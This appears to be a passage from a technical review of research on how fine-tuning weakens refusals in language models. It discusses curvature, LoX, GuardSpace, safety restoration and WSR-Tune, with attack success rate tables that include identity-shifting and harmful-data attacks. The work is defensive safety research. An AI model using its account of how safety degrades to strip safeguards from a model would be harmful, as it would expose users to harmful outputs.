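The experiments support parts of this account. Springer and colleagues found a steep Fisher spectrum and computed an overlap score between finished updates and the sensitive directions. They did not measure the coupling or track the safety loss during training, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

They describe the necessary curvature analysis as computationally prohibitive, but the coupling condition involves only the vector $Hg$, not the whole matrix $H$, and can be estimated from two gradients. An experimenter would compute the gradient at the starting weights and again after a tiny step along it. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, is approximately $Hg$. To test the time law, the experimenter could save the model every few steps and plot the safety loss against training steps on logarithmic axes. A slope of 4 would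 support the curvature account, and a slope of 2 would point to overlap from the start.

The overlap score failed under LoRA, and even under full fine-tuning it tracked the type of data better than the amount of damage. For the Qwen model, Springer and colleagues group the mathematics problems with the harmless datasets, which had clearly lower overlap. Yet those problems made the model nearly as harmful as the bad medical advice did. The score also requires the finished update, so it could warn a developer before deployment but not before fine-tuning.

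In June 2026, Turbal, Metevier, Springer and colleagues followed up with a more cautious version of the theory that keeps the fourth-power law. The earlier paper calls the damage "structurally inevitable" under its conditions and an intrinsic property of fine-tuning. The follow-up presents the conditions as sufficient for damage, says that curvature "can" cause drift into sensitive regions, and describes the Fisher matrix as a proxy for how much safety a model loses.

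Overlap at the start could explain much of the damage without any turning. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study what they call fine-tuning spillover, in which training on a few examples changes unrelated behaviour. For squared error, they prove a lower bound on spillover that depends on the overlap between tangent spaces, the sets of output changes that small weight changes can produce. As a rough example, suppose that fine-tuning raises the log-odds of answering harmless requests by 4, and that a harmful request's gradient has the same length as theirs and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to them. In the linear approximation, the log-odds of refusing the harmful request then fall by 2. If they started at 3, the chance of compliance rises from 5% to 27%.

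The gradients of two requests could be more similar than random directions, because both are requests for help and both pass through the same layers. Two random directions in eight billion dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.00001. Measuring the gradients' similarity at the start of fine-tuning would show how much of the damage remains to be explained by curvature.

The distance the weights move is a poor substitute for such measurements. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports that models whose weights moved equally far during training on a narrow task could differ in how much general ability they kept. Under fixed training conditions, however, general ability fell along much the same curve as the task loss improved, and many stabilising methods mainly slowed progress along that curve. The study concerns general abilities, not refusals, but the same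 could happen with safety. A method that protects refusals by slowing learning would look successful after a fixed number of steps, so a fair comparison also has to report how well the model learned the new task.

### Lost or merely outweighed

Fine-tuning may weaken refusals without removing what the model learned in safety training. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the losses of three chat models on 330 harmful examples before and after training on ordinary instructions. Across examples, the correlation between the losses before and after was about 0.99 with LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. On code, medical questions and reading comprehension, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space instead of erasing it.

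A correlation can't establish this, because it ignores changes that affect every example equally. If the loss on each harmful text fell by 5, each text would become about 150 times as probable, but the correlation would still be exactly 1. Ease of repair is better evidence, since a single refusal was enough to restore several damaged models.

Bach and colleagues also propose a repair that uses the free directions. They look for a change that raises the loss on harmful text while keeping the loss on the new task within a small tolerance. Their step is approximately

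$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}},$$

where $H_{\text{task}}$ is the curvature of the loss on the new task and $\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$ the gradient of the loss on harmful text. Multiplying by the inverse divides the step in each direction by the curvature there. If two directions have the same gradient but curvatures of 100 and 0.01, the step is 10,000 times as long in the flatter one. The repair therefore mostly uses directions that the new task leaves free. They report fewer harmful responses with little or no loss of performance on the task.

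### Strengthening the alignment update in advance

A developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on later users to repair it. Perin and colleagues therefore change the model before anyone else fine-tunes it. Their method, LoX (low-rank extrapolation), strengthens the main components of the update from alignment training:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\operatorname{Proj}_k(\Delta W).$$

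$W_{\text{base}}$ is the matrix before alignment, $\Delta W$ is the alignment update, and $\operatorname{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$ is the part of the update in its $k$ strongest components. For LLaMA-2-7B, $k$ was 6, the effective rank of the update, and $\alpha$ was 1.25. This multiplies the six strongest components of each matrix's update by 2.25 and leaves the others unchanged, with no further training.

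They compared LoX with a defence that mixes a small share of safety examples into the later training data. These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning:

| Later fine-tuning data | No protection | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Identity-shifting attack | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
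| Harmful examples (Pure Bad) | 63% | 9% | 57% |

Mixing in safety examples worked at least as well as LoX on the harmless datasets but did little against the harmful examples. It also requires whoever runs the fine-tuning to cooperate, which an attacker would not do. LoX doesn't need that cooperation, but the identity-shifting attack still succeeded on 42% of requests with LoX applied.

LoX hardly affected learning. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 36.5% with it and 37.1% without it, and a helpfulness score after training on Dolly rose slightly. Neither measure shows whether the stronger update makes the model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

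Perin and colleagues attribute the protection to a safety subspace in each matrix, made up of the strongest output patterns of the alignment update. They measured how much of the combined alignment and fine-tuning update lay in this subspace. The share fell after fine-tuning in every case and tended to fall further in models that lost more safety.

However, the subspace's share of the total update would fall even if fine-tuning left the safety components untouched. Suppose the alignment update has a squared length of 1, with 15% of it in the subspace. If fine-tuning adds an orthogonal update of the same length entirely outside the subspace, the share falls to 7.5%. Perin and colleagues compare lengths instead of squared lengths, and by that measure the new share is 0.71 times the old. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning erodes the safety components.

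They also find that LoX moves the model out of a narrow valley into a flatter region, where small changes to the weights have less effect on refusals. A larger safety margin would have the same result. Suppose a model refuses whenever a component's strength is above 1. If the strength starts at 2 and later training subtracts 1.5, it ends at 0.5 and the model complies. If LoX first raises the strength to 4.5, it ends at 3 and the model still refuses. This explanation works even if the component also affects things other than safety.

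A margin could also explain why the model aligned on 65,600 examples kept more of its safety after mathematics training than the one aligned on 22,500. The larger set may have pinned down more directions, or it may have moved the model further along the same ones, since a larger dataset often means more training steps. The exact rates are also uncertain. For the model with 65,600 examples, Perin and colleagues report an attack success rate after mathematics training of 15% in one experiment and 11% in the comparison with LoX.

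### Keeping updates away from harmful requests

A company that lets customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights can restrict the training itself. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such restriction, GuardSpace, which stops fine-tuning from changing how each layer processes a set of harmful prompts.

They run the prompts through the model and record the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a table $X$. From this they compute a matrix $P$ that removes every input pattern found in $X$, so $PX = 0$. A LoRA adapter normally changes the weight matrix by $BA$. GuardSpace makes the change $BAP$ instead, apart from a constant that keeps the starting weights the same. On the recorded inputs, this gives

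$$(W + BAP)X = WX + BA(PX) = WX.$$

Each matrix therefore gives the same outputs for these prompts whatever the values of $A$ and $B$. This holds in every layer, so the model starts its response to them from the same probabilities as before.

GuardSpace guarantees unchanged outputs for steps of any length, whereas a step in the null space of the Jacobian leaves them unchanged only to first order. GuardSpace's guarantee requires many more constraints, because it fixes the outputs of every adapted matrix and not just the model's final output.

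GuardSpace also starts the adapters from the 128 components of each weight matrix that matter least for the harmful prompts, and keeps the rest of the matrix fixed. It finds these components by multiplying the matrix by $XX^\top$, a summary of the recorded inputs, and decomposing the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on training data that included some unsafe examples. The table gives the share of responses that a classifier flagged as harmful after Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on mathematics. The original model's rate was 4.4%.

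| Unsafe share of the training data | Ordinary LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 2.4% |

GuardSpace kept the model at least as safe as the original in every case, and average mathematics accuracy was 25.9%, slightly higher than the 24.5% with ordinary LoRA. Most of the benefit came when the fine-tuning data included unsafe examples, since clean data did little damage here even without protection. On four other models, with 10% unsafe data, the average harmful rate was 7.6% with GuardSpace, compared with 53.5% for ordinary LoRA and 6.7% for the original models.

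Nearly all of the protection comes from the projection. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from the Llama model, the harmful rate with 10% unsafe data rose from 3.6% to 52.0%. When they removed only the special starting point, the rate rose from 3.6% to 5.2%.

Coverage again depends on the data. The rate was 24.8% when the projection used 120 harmful prompts and 4.4% when it used 220, and adding more made little difference. In this test, a few hundred prompts were therefore enough to protect against unseen requests. Mathematics accuracy stayed between about 27% and 28%, so the extra constraints barely interfered with learning the task.

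The guarantee may not stay exact with so many prompts. If 520 prompts average 15 tokens each, they supply 7,800 input patterns, but most matrices in Llama-2-7B have only 4,096 input dimensions. The patterns could span the whole space and leave no directions for training to change. In practice, a method like this probably has to treat very small eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the start of a response, because the tokens the model then writes were not among the recorded inputs. This may matter little for refusals, where the opening words often determine the rest.

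Springer and colleagues warn that null-space methods protect only temporarily, because curvature bends training back towards sensitive directions. Their warning applies when the gradient is orthogonal to those directions only at the start, but GuardSpace applies its projection at every step. In the two-weight example, a projection that fixes $w_1$ would keep it at 0 throughout training, however large its gradient under the new loss. The sensitive directions could still rotate for requests outside the recorded set. Over eight passes through the data, though, the attack success rate stayed near its minimum with the projection, while it rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it. The projection doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and can train without it.

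### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Defences like these are easiest to understand if safety has its own directions in weight space, which a developer can protect with little effect on anything else. Ponkshe and colleagues found evidence against this when they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Moving the weights within the strongest output patterns of the difference between the two versions increased both usefulness and harmfulness more than moving them within random patterns.

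They also tried using the patterns as a filter. They trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay within the strongest patterns. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy declined together, whereas harmfulness should have dropped much more if the patterns were specific to safety.

When Ponkshe and colleagues applied partial updates, accuracy and harmfulness rose together, though less closely in one model than in another. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the full mixture raised accuracy from 61% to 73% and a five-point harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. One partial update kept 58% of the gain in accuracy and 56% of the increase in harmfulness. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one partial update kept 46% of the gain but only 16% of the increase. Ponkshe and colleagues described safety subspaces as "not distinct" in the preprint's title and narrowed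 this to "not linearly distinct" in the published version. The narrower claim allows that a curved set of weights could still separate safety from other abilities.

Perin and colleagues' LoX results seem to conflict with this, but part of the disagreement may come from the kind of weight update studied. Their update came from preference training on one dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version also contains everything else the developer taught it, such as following instructions and solving problems, so its strongest patterns are more likely to serve general purposes.

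The two studies also tested different things. LoX moves the weights further in a direction known to increase refusals, whereas a subspace contains both a direction and its opposite. If one direction controlled only refusal, moving one way along it would make the model safer and moving the other way would make it more harmful, so harmful training would have a strong effect there. The finding that the same patterns amplify harmfulness is therefore compatible with a separate safety subspace. The evidence against such a subspace is that these patterns also improve performance in mathematics.

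LoX can work without a separate subspace if its six components increase the safety margin and the model tolerates their other effects. An experimenter could directly compare applying LoX to the base-to-instruct difference with filtering later updates using the patterns from preference training. They could also strengthen six randomly chosen components of the preference update by the same total amount. If this protected refusals as well as LoX did, the size of the change would matter more than which components were chosen.

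An October 2026 reply, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, suggests that partial separation is possible. Kim, Won and colleagues point out that freezing individual weights protects safety only crudely, because safety may depend on combinations of weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates based on the layer's typical inputs when the model refuses harmful requests. It then freezes the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest.

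Kim and colleagues measured how selective this protection is by computing the share of a layer's input activity, in squared length, that lay in the protected directions. When original weights were frozen, the share was 32% on safety examples and 29% on mathematics problems, a ratio of 1.12. The new coordinates raised the shares to 53% and 36%, a ratio of 1.48. They say that this does not imply complete separation. The result doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who studied the output patterns of updates, whereas WSR-Tune selects input patterns and can protect a different set for each output.

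How much the new coordinates help depends on the starting model. The table gives the attack success rate after later fine-tuning, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Protection | Safety-tuned Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 20.8% |
| 10% frozen, original weights | 34.0% | 9.2% |
| 10% frozen, new coordinates | 14.7% | 6.9% |

The advantage over freezing original weights is large in the first model but small in the chat model, where mathematics accuracy was also 1.4 points lower. Kim and colleagues tried two other output coordinate systems for the chat model, which should make little difference because the choice adds no information about safety. The attack success rates were 8.2% and 8.4%, leaving an advantage of one point or less. Freezing only 1% of the coefficients in the standard version gave a rate of 6.8%, about the same as freezing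 10%.
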